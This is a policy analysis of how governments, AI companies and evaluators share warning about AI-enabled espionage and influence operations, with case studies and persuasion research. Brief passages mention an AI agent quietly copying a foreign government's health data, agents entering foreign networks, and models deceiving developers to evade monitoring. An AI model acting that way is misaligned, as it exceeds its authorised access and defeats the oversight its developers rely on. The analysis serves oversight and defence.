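### Companies and the people who test their models

A company that runs a model on its own servers can read the requests, link accounts that behave alike and check what its own AI agents have been doing. No spy agency has a comparable view. But each company sees only the part of a campaign that uses its own models. If an attacker plans with one company's model and writes code with another's, each part may look innocent by itself.

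Companies can also be slow to report what they find, as Australia learned from OpenAI's late notice of the Medicare breach. A company's silence may therefore be only weak evidence that its model isn't being abused. Suppose an agency puts the chance that a foreign service is abusing a company's model at 20%, and thinks the company would detect and report such abuse within a month in only 30% of cases. A month without a report is certain if there is no abuse and 70% likely if there is, so the likelihood ratio is 0.7 and the probability falls only to about 15%. More reliable reporting would make the same silence more informative. If the company would report 90% of cases within a month, the probability would fall to about 2%.

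Evaluation institutes test what models can do. The best-known government institute is the UK AI Security Institute, founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and housed in the country's technology ministry. It tests frontier models, sometimes before release, under voluntary agreements with their developers. Private evaluators also depend on developers' consent. METR, an American non-profit, could examine Anthropic's internal data in 2026 because Anthropic gave it permission. An evaluator that publishes harsh findings risks getting less time with the next model, and no evaluator can expect access to a hostile country's military laboratory.

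### Spies and open sources

Security agencies can watch foreign laboratories that admit no testers through signals intelligence, which intercepts communications, and human intelligence, which relies on people with access. Only these methods have much chance of revealing what a government intends to do with a model, but the resulting reports are hard to share because a detailed warning can expose the source. An analyst may know that a foreign ministry has ordered a laboratory to prepare cyberattacks on a company's customers and still be unable to tell the company.

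Open-source researchers can publish what they find, so others can check it. A journalist, a university group or a small firm can compare satellite photographs of a data centre with electricity permits and job adverts, and an agency can use the result without risking anyone's life. American agencies have still found it hard to organise this work. Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* reports that the House of Representatives proposed major reforms of open-source intelligence in 2025, but the final act left them out. The House is trying again with a 2026 bill that would require the director of national intelligence to tell Congress how much money and how many staff each programme devotes to open-source intelligence.

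The same bill could hinder researchers outside government. According to the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence, it would enforce restrictions on satellite companies with government contracts to stop them from publishing sensitive images when this could harm national security. That may be reasonable for images of troop movements. If officials also applied the restrictions to images of data centres, they would weaken one of the few outside checks on their own claims about foreign AI projects.

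### What agencies and AI companies tell each other

American policy in 2026 has been to bring security agencies and AI companies closer together. In a June memo, President Trump told the FBI and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the 18 American intelligence agencies, to build "deep, proactive" relationships with frontier AI companies (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump memo pushes national-security agencies to move faster on AI*).

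The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and protects sensitive government networks. On 8 December it said that foreign spies were targeting AI companies' technology and staff, and that it was helping to defend them, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms to defend against* (2026). The statement followed reports that laboratories had paused research on cryptography, the mathematics behind secret codes, under pressure from the agency. Reuters had also reported that the NSA was considering new rules that might require security clearances for sensitive AI work on cryptography and give the agency a first look at any significant code-breaking result.

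The NSA denied slowing down technology but did not say whether it had asked companies to pause or narrow their research (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*). Seeing such research first would greatly help the agency with warning, since it would learn of broken encryption before almost anyone else. It would also create a serious conflict of interest, because the NSA reads foreign messages and so has a reason to keep a newly found weakness secret, while hospitals and banks that use the same encryption need to know about it quickly.

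The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence wants a more formal exchange. Its *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) describes a three-year pilot in which the NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center would help share threat information with frontier developers. The committee had repeatedly heard that nobody was engaging the leading AI firms properly about foreign spying. It therefore directs the FBI and the National Counterintelligence and Security Center, which coordinates American efforts against foreign spies, to brief AI companies and researchers and to ask them about foreign misuse of their products, signs of intrusion, attempts to copy a model's abilities, sabotage and any emerging concerns.

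This is close to a list of indicators that only companies can observe, and it would be a real improvement. But the companies would answer voluntarily, so an agency would probably hear a lot about Chinese attempts to copy American models, where it and the companies share an interest, and less about an embarrassing failure by a company's own AI agent.

The House committee's version would also expand the NSA centre and strengthen requirements to share information on AI threats. Neither committee's version is law. On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the annual defence bill, and the House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) includes the intelligence act as one of its nine divisions. Both chambers must still pass the bill and the president must sign it. Last year's open-source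 reforms disappeared, so it is worth checking each provision against the final act before relying on it.

### The CIA's briefings on Chinese AI

The most contentious arrangement became public that same day, when the Washington Post reported that the CIA was giving leading American AI companies some top-secret intelligence about China's AI work. TechSpot's *The CIA is now briefing OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on China's AI* (2026) summarises the report, which relies on one current and two former officials. One former official said the CIA had built a new unit to do this. Two of the three officials named OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's AI company as recipients, but the Post could not confirm who takes part or how detailed the briefings are. The current official said Congress had been notified.

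The briefings reportedly cover where China is advancing, where it is struggling and which American technologies its spies are after. American agencies have warned companies for years that spies want their secrets, which is ordinary defensive work. Telling companies where their Chinese competitors are struggling is much harder to justify. In 2014, President Obama banned collecting intelligence to give American companies an advantage, and a 2022 order by President Biden repeated that collecting foreign trade secrets for that purpose is not a legitimate objective. The CIA declined to explain how the briefings fit with Biden's order.

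The agency could defend sharing the material with AI companies in at least two ways. First, Biden's wording concerns the purpose of collection, so the agency could say that it gathered the material for national security and shared it only afterwards. Second, it could cite the Cold War precedent of passing stolen Soviet weapons plans to American defence contractors. The precedent is imperfect because those contractors were building aircraft and missiles to beat the Soviet Union's, whereas AI companies also compete with Chinese firms to sell subscriptions to the public.

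China objected the next day. Its foreign ministry spokesperson, Mao Ning, said Beijing was "gravely concerned" (Stan, 2026, *China ‘gravely concerned’ by report of CIA intelligence for US AI labs*). Mao accused American intelligence agencies of treating competition as a security issue and stealing other countries' trade secrets, and said China would protect its businesses' interests. China has an obvious interest in saying so, and American officials accuse its own spies of stealing technology on a large scale. The objection is still useful evidence of how Beijing will interpret American laboratories' behaviour. If an American company's AI agent accidentally entered a Chinese network, Chinese investigators would now find it harder to believe that the CIA was not involved.

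The briefings can also lead analysts to count the same evidence twice. If the CIA tells a company's executives that a Chinese laboratory is six months behind, the agency may later hear that estimate from a senator or an allied government as the industry's view. To prevent this, agencies should log what they tell each company and when, and ask companies how they know what they report.

### What companies have to report

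Voluntary information sharing leaves gaps, and American states have begun to fill some of them through legislation. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, and to alert an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act will require them to report such incidents within 72 hours from January 2027.

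The time limit for reporting starts when the company discovers the incident, so a company that looks less carefully gets more time. In the Medicare case, counting from 12 August, a 72-hour limit would have run out by 15 August and a 15-day limit by 27 August, both well before OpenAI emailed Australia on 10 September. Neither limit would have shortened the weeks between the breach in June and its discovery.

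California's SB 53 would probably not have covered the Medicare breach. The law covers harm from a catastrophic risk, a loss of control that kills or injures someone, and a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. An agent that quietly copies health statistics does not obviously fit any of these. The theft of a model's weights (its trained parameters) counts only if it results in death or injury. If a foreign intelligence service stole the weights and used them without killing or injuring anyone, the law would not require a report, although few events matter more to the strategic balance.

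The reports also go to state officials, who have no duty to warn a foreign victim. A rule designed with relations between states in mind would need a lower reporting threshold, covering any unauthorised entry into a foreign government's network, and would name someone in the victim's country who must be told. The company could send a short notice within 72 hours, because a government deciding whether to retaliate can't wait for perfect information, and a fuller account within 15 days, because early facts are often wrong.

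### The offices that closed in 2025

While the agencies moved closer to AI companies, the American government was dismantling much of its capacity to track foreign influence campaigns. In February 2025, Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency placed on leave staff who had worked on election disinformation. In April, Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed the office that had succeeded the State Department's Global Engagement Center. In August, Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, announced deep cuts to her office and closed its Foreign Malign Influence Center, moving some of the center's functions elsewhere.

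Officials mainly cited cost and free speech. Bondi wanted to free resources for more pressing priorities and to end what she saw as a risk of political abuse. Rubio accused his department's office of spending heavily to silence Americans. Gabbard called the influence centre redundant and said the previous administration had used it to justify suppressing speech.

In the Senate committee's report of August 2026, five Republican senators criticize the Department of Homeland Security's intelligence office for analyzing domestic terrorism that had no foreign link. They also criticize it for joining the short-lived Disinformation Governance Board, which they call "an effort to restrict American speech".

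Critics replied that Russia, China and Iran had not stopped their campaigns. James Rubin, who had led the Global Engagement Center, called the closure of the State Department office unilateral disarmament. Defenders of the Foreign Malign Influence Center said it made little sense to close the center as redundant, because its job had been to prevent duplication by bringing together other agencies' work.

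An office that tracks foreign propaganda will inevitably come across citizens who repeat it, and a government can misuse that knowledge. That risk justifies tight rules, which the administration could have imposed while keeping the staff together. The closures also made official reports harder to compare over time, because a fall in reports of foreign campaigns after 2025 could simply mean that the government had looked less.

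Congress has since asked for some of this work to resume. The House bill would require the intelligence agencies to publish a list of organisations tied to the United Front Work Department, the Chinese Communist Party body that coordinates much of the party's influence work.

### Watching foreign campaigns without watching citizens

In the United States, the First Amendment protects citizens' political speech even when it repeats a foreign government's claims. Intelligence agencies may generally target foreigners abroad, but they need a court order to target an American's communications. The Senate bill would go further by barring the homeland security office from collecting any information on "U.S. persons", a legal category that covers citizens and permanent residents. It would also limit the legal definition of intelligence to foreign intelligence and counterintelligence.

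Analysts often learn whether an influence campaign is foreign only at the end of an investigation, because language models write fluent local slang and foreign services pay local people to post. An agency that must prove a foreign link before it looks at anything will miss the best disguised campaigns, but one that may look at everything first will end up keeping files on its own citizens. The Senate committee recognised this problem for terrorism, and its limits on domestic work would still let the homeland security office and the National Counterterrorism Center respond to an attack of unknown origin and find out whether the people involved have foreign connections. Influence campaigns of unknown origin need a similar exception, with a short time limit.

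France has a model worth copying. VIGINUM, a unit that the government created in 2021 under the prime minister's defence and security secretariat, works from publicly accessible online content and looks for foreign digital interference. Four features together define it:

- The campaign threatens the fundamental interests of the nation.
- The content is plainly inaccurate or misleading.
- Someone spreads it artificially or automatically, on a massive scale and deliberately.
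- A foreign state or a foreign non-state body takes part, directly or indirectly.

A citizen who sincerely posts a false Russian story fails most of these tests. Analysts can start with how the material spreads, such as hundreds of accounts posting the same text within a minute, and investigate who is posting only if that pattern holds. The accuracy test is the weakest of the four, because officials have to judge what is true and because a campaign built on real stolen documents might contain nothing false. An ethics and scientific committee oversees the unit's work, which gives some protection against a government that wanted to use the unit against its opponents.

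Limits like these must be enforced, and much American oversight happens in secret. The committee approved the Senate bill by 14 votes to 3. Two of the three opponents, Senators Martin Heinrich and Ron Wyden, objected that the committee had refused to debate certain classified activities. Outsiders cannot judge that dispute. Wyden also tried to restore protections for whistleblowers, but lost by 9 votes to 8. That vote matters for warning as well as for civil liberties, because an analyst who thinks a superior has buried a warning, or is spying on citizens to produce one, needs a safe way to tell Congress.

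### One warning office or a network

Because the evidence is so scattered, somebody has to put it together. The American government had a central office for this, the National Indications Center, but closed it in 1975. It later gave the task to a national intelligence officer for warning, then abolished that post in 2011. Since then everyone has shared responsibility for warning, which in practice can leave no one accountable for a missed warning.

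For AI, the nearest thing to a central body is the Pentagon's Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) reproduces the law, which required the secretary of defence to establish the committee by 1 April 2026. The deputy secretary of defence and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead it. The committee must assess how adversaries may use AI, including any pursuit of artificial general intelligence, and propose defences. A report to Congress is due by 31 January 2027, and the department must publish the unclassified part.

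The committee is senior enough to move money and change policy, but it could not run a warning system. It is required to meet only once every three months, while a new model can change the situation in a week. All its listed members come from the defence department, so the CIA, the FBI, the diplomats and the companies have no guaranteed seats. The law also ends its mandate on 31 December 2027. The January report will still be a useful test of whether the Pentagon has thought about evidence. A good report would identify which developments abroad would change the Pentagon's plans and who is responsible for spotting them, rather than only describing the technology and asking for money.

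A central warning office can notice that three agencies are repeating one source, compare a company's log with an intercepted message, and tell a minister that the signs are significant when taken together. Inspectors also have someone to question afterwards. But the office's analysts may come to think alike, and a single politician can shut it, as Gabbard showed in 2025. A network is more resilient and keeps analysts near their sources, but it works badly when each member holds a weak sign and waits for someone else to speak first.

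The better design is probably a small central desk added to the existing network. The agencies, institutes and companies would go on collecting, while the desk would keep the list of indicators, follow up on missing reports and have the authority to warn leaders directly. The Senate bill includes a somewhat similar body, a task force to coordinate warning of Chinese military aggression against Taiwan. The House bill would create a chief AI officer for the intelligence agencies, but Federal News Network describes the job as mainly advising on AI and leading the agencies' efforts to adopt it. The person leading AI adoption shouldn't also decide whether to warn about AI's dangers.

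An inspector can test any of these designs with an inexpensive drill. Late on a Friday, a company that has agreed to help sends the government a realistic report, clearly marked as a drill, that one of its AI agents has broken into a foreign ministry. The inspector then times how long the report takes to reach someone with the authority to telephone the other government.

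## Information operations

Most of the influence campaigns OpenAI has exposed since 2024 reached almost nobody. The two it reported in October 2026, one Russian and one Iranian, did much better. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (2026), OpenAI rated them 5 and 4 on a six-point scale on which few campaigns score above 2. Both campaigns used AI for some of the office work, but they found an audience through old methods, namely a front organisation and invented journalists.

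To judge how dangerous such a campaign is, an analyst has to distinguish between activity, reach and effect. Activity is what the operators do, such as publishing articles. Reach is how many people outside the operation see the material or pass it on. Effect is a change in what those people believe or do. Analysts can be tempted to report activity as if it were effect, because activity is the easiest to count but governments mostly care about effect.

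### The Iranian and Russian operations of October 2026

The Iranian operation, which OpenAI calls Bogus Bylines, invented seven journalists. *Iran's Borrowed Faces* (Mina, 2026) describes one of them, Ervin B. Hoskins, who posed as an American freelance writer and had accounts on four social networks. The operators gave ChatGPT their English drafts and asked how well each one met a particular publication's submission guidelines. They approved the changes they liked, then asked it to write a covering email to the editor. OpenAI found almost 100 of the articles in roughly a dozen outlets, published between July 2025 and October 2026. One outlet had nearly two million Facebook followers (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*).

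One Hoskins column appeared in a small Florida weekly, the Port St. Joe Star. Mina, citing the Washington Post, reports that it came through PeaceVoice, an organisation that had supplied the Star with articles for years. The publisher did not check the author because he trusted PeaceVoice and thought the column suited his readers.

No single observer had all the evidence. OpenAI could see the prompts, most of them in Persian. Editors saw a competent column by a plausible writer. Anyone who looked closely at Hoskins's social media accounts could find location data pointing to Iran. Meta removed his Instagram account in August, two months before OpenAI's report. An agency that checked the bylines on war commentary against public location data might have caught the operation without OpenAI's help, but it still would not have known who was paying. OpenAI thought the campaign looked like the work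 of a firm for hire but could not identify the firm.

The Russian operators, whom OpenAI calls Dark Clark, ran the Social Research Center through an invented leader, Mia Clark. The center claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America, but its main purpose was to damage Ukraine's reputation in the region. Its local employees, who apparently did not know they were working for Russians, did real research and produced most of what the center published.

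The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to an unknown superior, but also to draft fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. During anti-government protests in Bolivia in May 2026, they released a recording in which an employee of the state water company seemed to say that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The government denied this. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that the operators also claimed to have posed as Lima's education authority and told schools to hold events about Ukraine that mentioned Stepan Bandera. Many Poles blame Bandera's Ukrainian nationalist movement for wartime massacres. Matching stories appeared in the Peruvian and Polish press, some with a reaction from a Polish member of the European Parliament.

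People who report to a superior have a reason to exaggerate, and OpenAI found that these operators took credit for events they had nothing to do with. An agency that intercepted the same reports would also have trouble telling which claims were true. There is outside evidence that other people noticed the fakes in the Bolivian and Peruvian cases, but none that anybody changed their mind about Ukraine.

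### The Breakout Scale

OpenAI's ratings use the Breakout Scale. Nimmo (2020) proposed the scale because outsiders can rarely measure changes in opinion during a campaign but can observe how its material spreads. Nimmo calls the place where operators first plant a message its insertion point. A breakout occurs when the message spreads from there into a new community without the operators' help.

| Category | How far the material has spread |
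|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform |
| 2 | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one platform |
| 3 | Several communities on several platforms |
| 4 | Mainstream media |
| 5 | Politicians, celebrities or other prominent people who repeat it |
| 6 | A policy response or other concrete action, or a call for violence |

OpenAI put the social media comments from Bogus Bylines in Category 2 because they drew few likes or replies, and the articles in Category 4 because they appeared in established outlets. The 4 is fair by Nimmo's rules, although the operators sent the articles straight to editors, which arguably makes the outlets the insertion point and means nothing had broken out. Nimmo counts it as a breakout when Russian military intelligence pitched stolen Democratic Party emails to journalists in 2016. A 4 is harder to justify for the pieces on Daily Kos,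 an American political site, because they appeared on a community page that staff do not review in advance. If a senator had quoted Hoskins, the campaign would have risen to Category 5.

OpenAI rated Dark Clark Category 5, the highest rating it has given. The Polish politician's reaction supports that rating. The operation would have reached Category 6 if a Peruvian school had held one of the events, or if Bolivian officials had changed a policy because of the recording. Official denials are hard to rate because a government that answers a rumour also spreads it to new people. An agency should record the rating from before the government responded.

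Nimmo was investigating influence campaigns for OpenAI by 2024, so the company is grading its own cases on its own investigator's scale, but the categories are public and anyone can check a grade against the published evidence. None of the first five state-backed operations that OpenAI reported that year scored above 2, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops*. Nimmo explained in a story carried by Michigan Public (2024) that AI gave the operators more volume and better translation but did not help with their main problem, distribution. The October operators solved that problem by using other people's audiences. OpenAI has now exposed 30 operations, and those that got material into real media outlets tended to reach further than those that relied on fake accounts.

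The scale has weaknesses, most of which its author admits. It gives a rough estimate of potential impact, so a campaign can receive a high grade but have little effect. In 2016 the Internet Research Agency, a Russian propaganda company, secretly organised two opposing rallies in Houston. The rallies would seem to count as concrete action, but fewer than a dozen anti-Muslim protesters came, facing about 60 counter-protesters. A campaign's grade can also fall over time, so each grade needs a date.

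Secret conversations are a bigger gap. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the scale works poorly for operations that do not depend on wide exposure. Anthropic reported one such operation in September 2026. Someone gave Claude roughly 8,400 Telegram posts by an Iranian activist, told it to imitate his writing, and used the results in conversations with people who did not know the messages were imitations. The operation would score very low on the scale, though a few such conversations could expose a whole circle of dissidents.

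### What AI changes at each stage

AI can produce a biography, a portrait and months of past posts for a fake persona in an afternoon, so a full profile is now weak evidence that a person exists. In June 2026 OpenAI banned accounts, probably Chinese, whose operators posed as Americans from a variety of backgrounds to criticise data centres in the United States (OpenAI, *“Data Center Bandwagon” Campaign*, 2026). Other operators use the names of real people. A pro-Russian campaign promoted an Israel-based think tank with research attributed to the wrong academics (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*, 2026). An email to a supposed author would have exposed the false attribution.

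Clumsy grammar from translation used to reveal foreign campaigns, but it is no longer a useful sign. The operators behind the data-centre campaign wrote their prompts in Chinese and received posts in English. They also asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage interactions across several platforms, according to OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026).

AI has also weakened the best-known sign of coordination, many accounts posting the same text. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* describes how operators have long copied one message across accounts because people are more likely to believe a claim they have seen several times. A language model can word the message differently each time. French investigators at VIGINUM, who begin by looking for signs of artificial spread, would then have to look for accounts that change subject together or always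 engage with the same posts within minutes of one another. Real activists do this too, so an agency needs to know how often it happens in ordinary campaigns.

The table suggests indicators for each stage. Nobody has measured their likelihood ratios.

| Stage | Activity | Reach | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personas | Writers appear with no employer, phone number or colleagues | Editors or officials deal with them as real people | Someone hires them or confides in them |
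| Content | A site's output jumps without new staff, or model instructions remain in the text | Unconnected outlets repeat the story | People act on a forged notice |
| Translation | One argument appears in several languages within hours | Native speakers share it | Local politicians adopt a claim first made abroad |
| Targeting | Operators rewrite one message for many groups or publications | Members of a group pass on the version made for them | The group's opinions move away from those of similar groups |
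| Conversation | Accounts send long, factual replies within seconds at any hour | Real users stay for several turns | The same users answer a survey differently afterwards |
| Coordination | Accounts with different wording change subject together | Outsiders join the discussion | Users overestimate how many people hold a view |

Evidence for the activity column arrives first and deserves the least weight. An agency can use it to decide where to look, but needs evidence from the reach column before warning a minister.

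### The warning about swarms

AI could eventually run all these stages together. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science* in 2026) warns of groups of AI agents that keep persistent identities, remember earlier exchanges and pursue a shared aim with little human supervision. Each agent would write in its own style and adapt to the replies it received. For example, a hundred fake accounts could join a town's parenting group, talk about schools for a month, and then begin to agree with one another about the mayor. The paper's main concern is false consensus, because people judge what is reasonable partly by what others around them seem to think.

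This is a forecast, and they acknowledge that the ultimate impact is not settled. Asking a chatbot for login code, as the Chinese operators did in June, is far less advanced than what they forecast. But every component exists, and agents that can spend a day on a software project can presumably keep up a few dozen friendly conversations. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), a follow-up paper by Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, considers the risks for democracy and development in Africa.

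One particularly practical proposal from the group is for platforms to release a simulated swarm in a closed copy of their network before an election, to test whether their detectors flag it. An agency could ask for the results, including how many genuine communities the detectors flagged by mistake.

### How persuasive AI is

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), also published in *Science*, describes three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked for about nine minutes with one of 19 models that tried to persuade them, and rated the statement again. The researchers compared them with people who had no such conversation.

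The most effective technique was simply to tell models to provide facts and evidence. This moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 points when models were told only to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point, and ten times as much training compute added about 1.6 points. Some techniques borrowed from psychology, such as recasting an argument in the listener's own moral terms, moved opinion less than the basic instruction to be persuasive.

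Additional training made small models much more persuasive. In one method, the model wrote at least 12 replies at each turn, and a second model picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This raised a small open-weight model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, which matched or exceeded that of one version of GPT-4o, then a leading commercial model. Agencies should not assume that only states with access to frontier models can run persuasive chatbots. The methods that increased persuasion also made the models' claims less accurate. A month after participants talked to GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the original effect remained.

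People's choice of candidate is harder to change than their opinions on policy. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin et al., *Nature*, 2025) reports experiments in which chatbots argued for leading candidates before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. In the American experiment, a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one supporting Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. The larger effect is about four times what earlier researchers measured for video advertisements. In Canada and Poland, opposing voters moved by about 10 points. The chatbots were much less persuasive when the researchers stopped them from using facts.

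By June 2026, AI was more persuasive than the best human persuaders in text conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared AI with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the issues and were paid to prepare. AI still moved people's views 4.6 points further than the debaters did. Afterwards, 43 of the debaters were coached with a tool that showed what the AI would have said in their place. They then used 54% more checkable facts per conversation but did not become significantly more persuasive.

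The gap disappeared when the researchers made the AI write at human speed and length. The human debaters had averaged 54 words per reply and taken about 95 seconds, while the AI had written 294 words almost instantly. So the AI's advantage seems to come from delivering more information faster, and it may shrink on platforms where people post one or two sentences at a time. In a separate test, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations for Save the Children, which is stronger evidence of persuasion than a change on a survey scale.

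There is much less evidence from real operations. Wack and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, studied a propaganda site with ties to Russia before and after it adopted AI. Afterwards, the site published more disinformation and covered a wider range of subjects. In a survey experiment, the AI-assisted articles were about as persuasive as the earlier ones. Because the study compares a single site over time, a bigger budget or new managers could explain part of the change.

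The operators had gained more articles of the same quality, which achieves little without more readers. If a site goes from 10 articles a day to 25, but the same 2,000 visitors still read two each, its reach has not changed. In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, an essay on AI and elections, Simon and Altay (2025) argue that propaganda was never in short supply, that people already ignore nearly everything available, and that those who seek out false political stories mostly agree with them already.

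A hypothetical example shows how a chatbot campaign's effect can be limited by how few people talk to the chatbots. Suppose the campaign's posts reach a million people, and one in a thousand has a full conversation with a chatbot. If each conversation shifts that person's opinion by 10 points, and 4 of those points remain after a month, the average shift among the million people is then 0.004 points. The experiments avoided this problem by recruiting people and paying them to take part.

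Simon and Altay are right that volume is poor evidence of effect, and an analyst who has only volume data should say so. Their reassurance is less reliable as a forecast, because they wrote before the contest with the debaters and before Bogus Bylines got into newspapers that people already read. Their argument is weakest for chatbots that people choose to consult, because these already have an audience.

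### The Pravda network and chatbots' answers

The Pravda network is a large group of websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin social media accounts in dozens of languages. VIGINUM exposed part of it in February 2024. The sites publish millions of articles a year but have very few human readers, so some researchers suspect that the articles are meant to be read by machines. AI companies train their models on text from the web, and chatbots search the web to answer questions. In both cases, chatbots could repeat the network's claims to people who would never visit its sites.

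In March 2025 NewsGuard, an American company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims spread by the pro-Russian Pravda network. The chatbots repeated the claims in 33% of answers. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov et al., 2025) disputes the alarming interpretation of this result. It reports a test of four chatbots in which only 5% of answers contained false claims and 8% referred to the network, often to debunk it. Most of the references came in response to questions so narrow that hardly anyone else had written on the subject. Researchers call such a gap in the available information a data void.

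The choice of questions explains some of the difference. NewsGuard included leading questions and requests from someone who wanted to spread the falsehood, which tests safeguards fairly but doesn't reliably show what ordinary users see. A chatbot can also repeat a Russian claim it found outside the network's articles. Only 56 of NewsGuard's 450 answers (12%) linked to those articles.

An agency can look for the cause by asking the same question with web search switched on and off. If the false claim disappears without search, the chatbot is getting it from current web pages, and the company can block those sites or reliable publishers can post accurate pages on the subject. If the claim persists, it is probably in the training data, which is much harder to correct. Based on the 2025 evidence, data voids look like the better explanation for most cases. Companies have since replaced the models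 used in both tests, so agencies should repeat the tests every few months with questions their own citizens ask. They should ask in their citizens' languages, because a small language with few news sites has more data voids than English.

### Fabricated media in a crisis

Analysts can spend weeks investigating a network of websites, but during a military crisis they may have only minutes to judge whether something is fake. India attacked targets in Pakistan on 7 May 2025, after gunmen killed tourists in Indian-controlled Kashmir, and the two nuclear-armed states fought until a ceasefire on 10 May. During the fighting, a video spread in which Pakistan's military spokesman, Ahmed Sharif Chaudhry, seemed to admit the loss of two fighter jets. Someone had used AI to put new words over footage of a 2024 press conference. Hundreds of thousands of people saw the video on X, and several Indian news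 outlets reported it as true before fact-checkers found the original footage.

Much of the other false material needed no AI. People passed off scenes from video games as combat, and Indian television channels reported a naval attack on the port of Karachi that never took place. An agency that ran every clip through an AI detector would have cleared the old footage, because that footage was real.

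Reach matters less in these conditions, since a fake seen by only one person can do terrible harm if that person commands an air force. The clip of the spokesman also had almost no value as evidence until someone had confirmed its origin. Forgers had reason to make it whether or not Pakistan had lost the jets, so it was about as likely to appear in either case (a likelihood ratio close to 1).

Preparation helps more than sophisticated software. An agency can keep an archive of past briefings by the officials whom forgers are most likely to imitate, so that staff can quickly compare backgrounds and uniforms. It can also agree in advance on a telephone number at which the other side will confirm or deny a statement. The agency should measure how long its checks take. If a check takes two hours and leaders have 30 minutes to decide, the result will come too late, and the only safe rule is that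 nobody acts on a recording alone. A minister who has seen many fakes may also dismiss a genuine admission or order, so the agency should report "unverified" separately from "false".

### Signs that an analyst is misreading a campaign

Some mistakes are visible in the analyst's own report, and an inspector can look for them without knowing anything secret.

- The main figure counts posts, accounts or articles. Nimmo's example is Spamouflage, a pro-Chinese network with hundreds of accounts on three platforms, where all the reactions to its posts came from other accounts in the network.
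- The evidence of success comes from the operators. Dark Clark's reports to its superior would have made an impressive intelligence file.
- The report credits the campaign with a mood that was there before. Bolivians were already protesting when the recording about the water supply appeared. To claim an effect, the analyst needs a comparison with similar people whom the campaign did not reach.
- The report treats "foreign", "false" and "AI-written" as the same thing. Mina points out that the invented journalists may have made legitimate criticisms of American policy. Readers who agreed with them were not foreign agents.
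- A drop in reported campaigns becomes a drop in campaigns, even though Washington has closed several of the offices that used to look for them.
- The analyst takes one company's refusal as the end of a plot. In February 2026 OpenAI said that ChatGPT had refused to help someone linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, as Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports. OpenAI had already warned, in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), that operators increasingly seemed to use several companies' models, so the next question is where that person went afterwards.

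## The gap in AI capability between states

American companies sell access to the strongest AI models, and the best Chinese models are a few months behind. Whether that gives the United States power over China depends on what Americans can do in those months. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the gap as time to prepare. Defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix their weaknesses before anyone can download an equally capable model without safeguards. An attacker could use the same months to break into a rival's networks while the rival still lacked the tools to find its weaknesses.

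A lead in AI would clearly matter if the leader's models could do something of military value that a rival's models could not do in any number of attempts. It would matter more if the leader's models were also improving faster. But a lead doesn't help a country whose soldiers, officials and companies don't use the models. Tests now provide fairly good public evidence of what models can do, but the evidence on how fast they are improving comes mostly from one company, and the evidence on military use is limited.

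### Measuring the gap in months

Analysts usually report the gap as a lag, meaning how much earlier a leading model first scored as high as the model being compared. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured this lag on 3 December 2026 with an index that combines many tests. The best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

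These figures depend on the date used. When Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, the lag was 64 days, and it then grew by a day every day because no better open-weight model came out. Moonshot had been selling access to the model since 23 October (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*), and counting from that date gives 52 days. An agency that measures the lag only after impressive Chinese releases will always find China close behind, so it should measure on fixed dates.

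Trends in the lag are also easy to extrapolate badly. Dborin, in *Prediction*, used the same kind of lag to forecast that an open model at the frontier would come out on 3 December 2026. On that day, Raschka counted a lag of 93 days.

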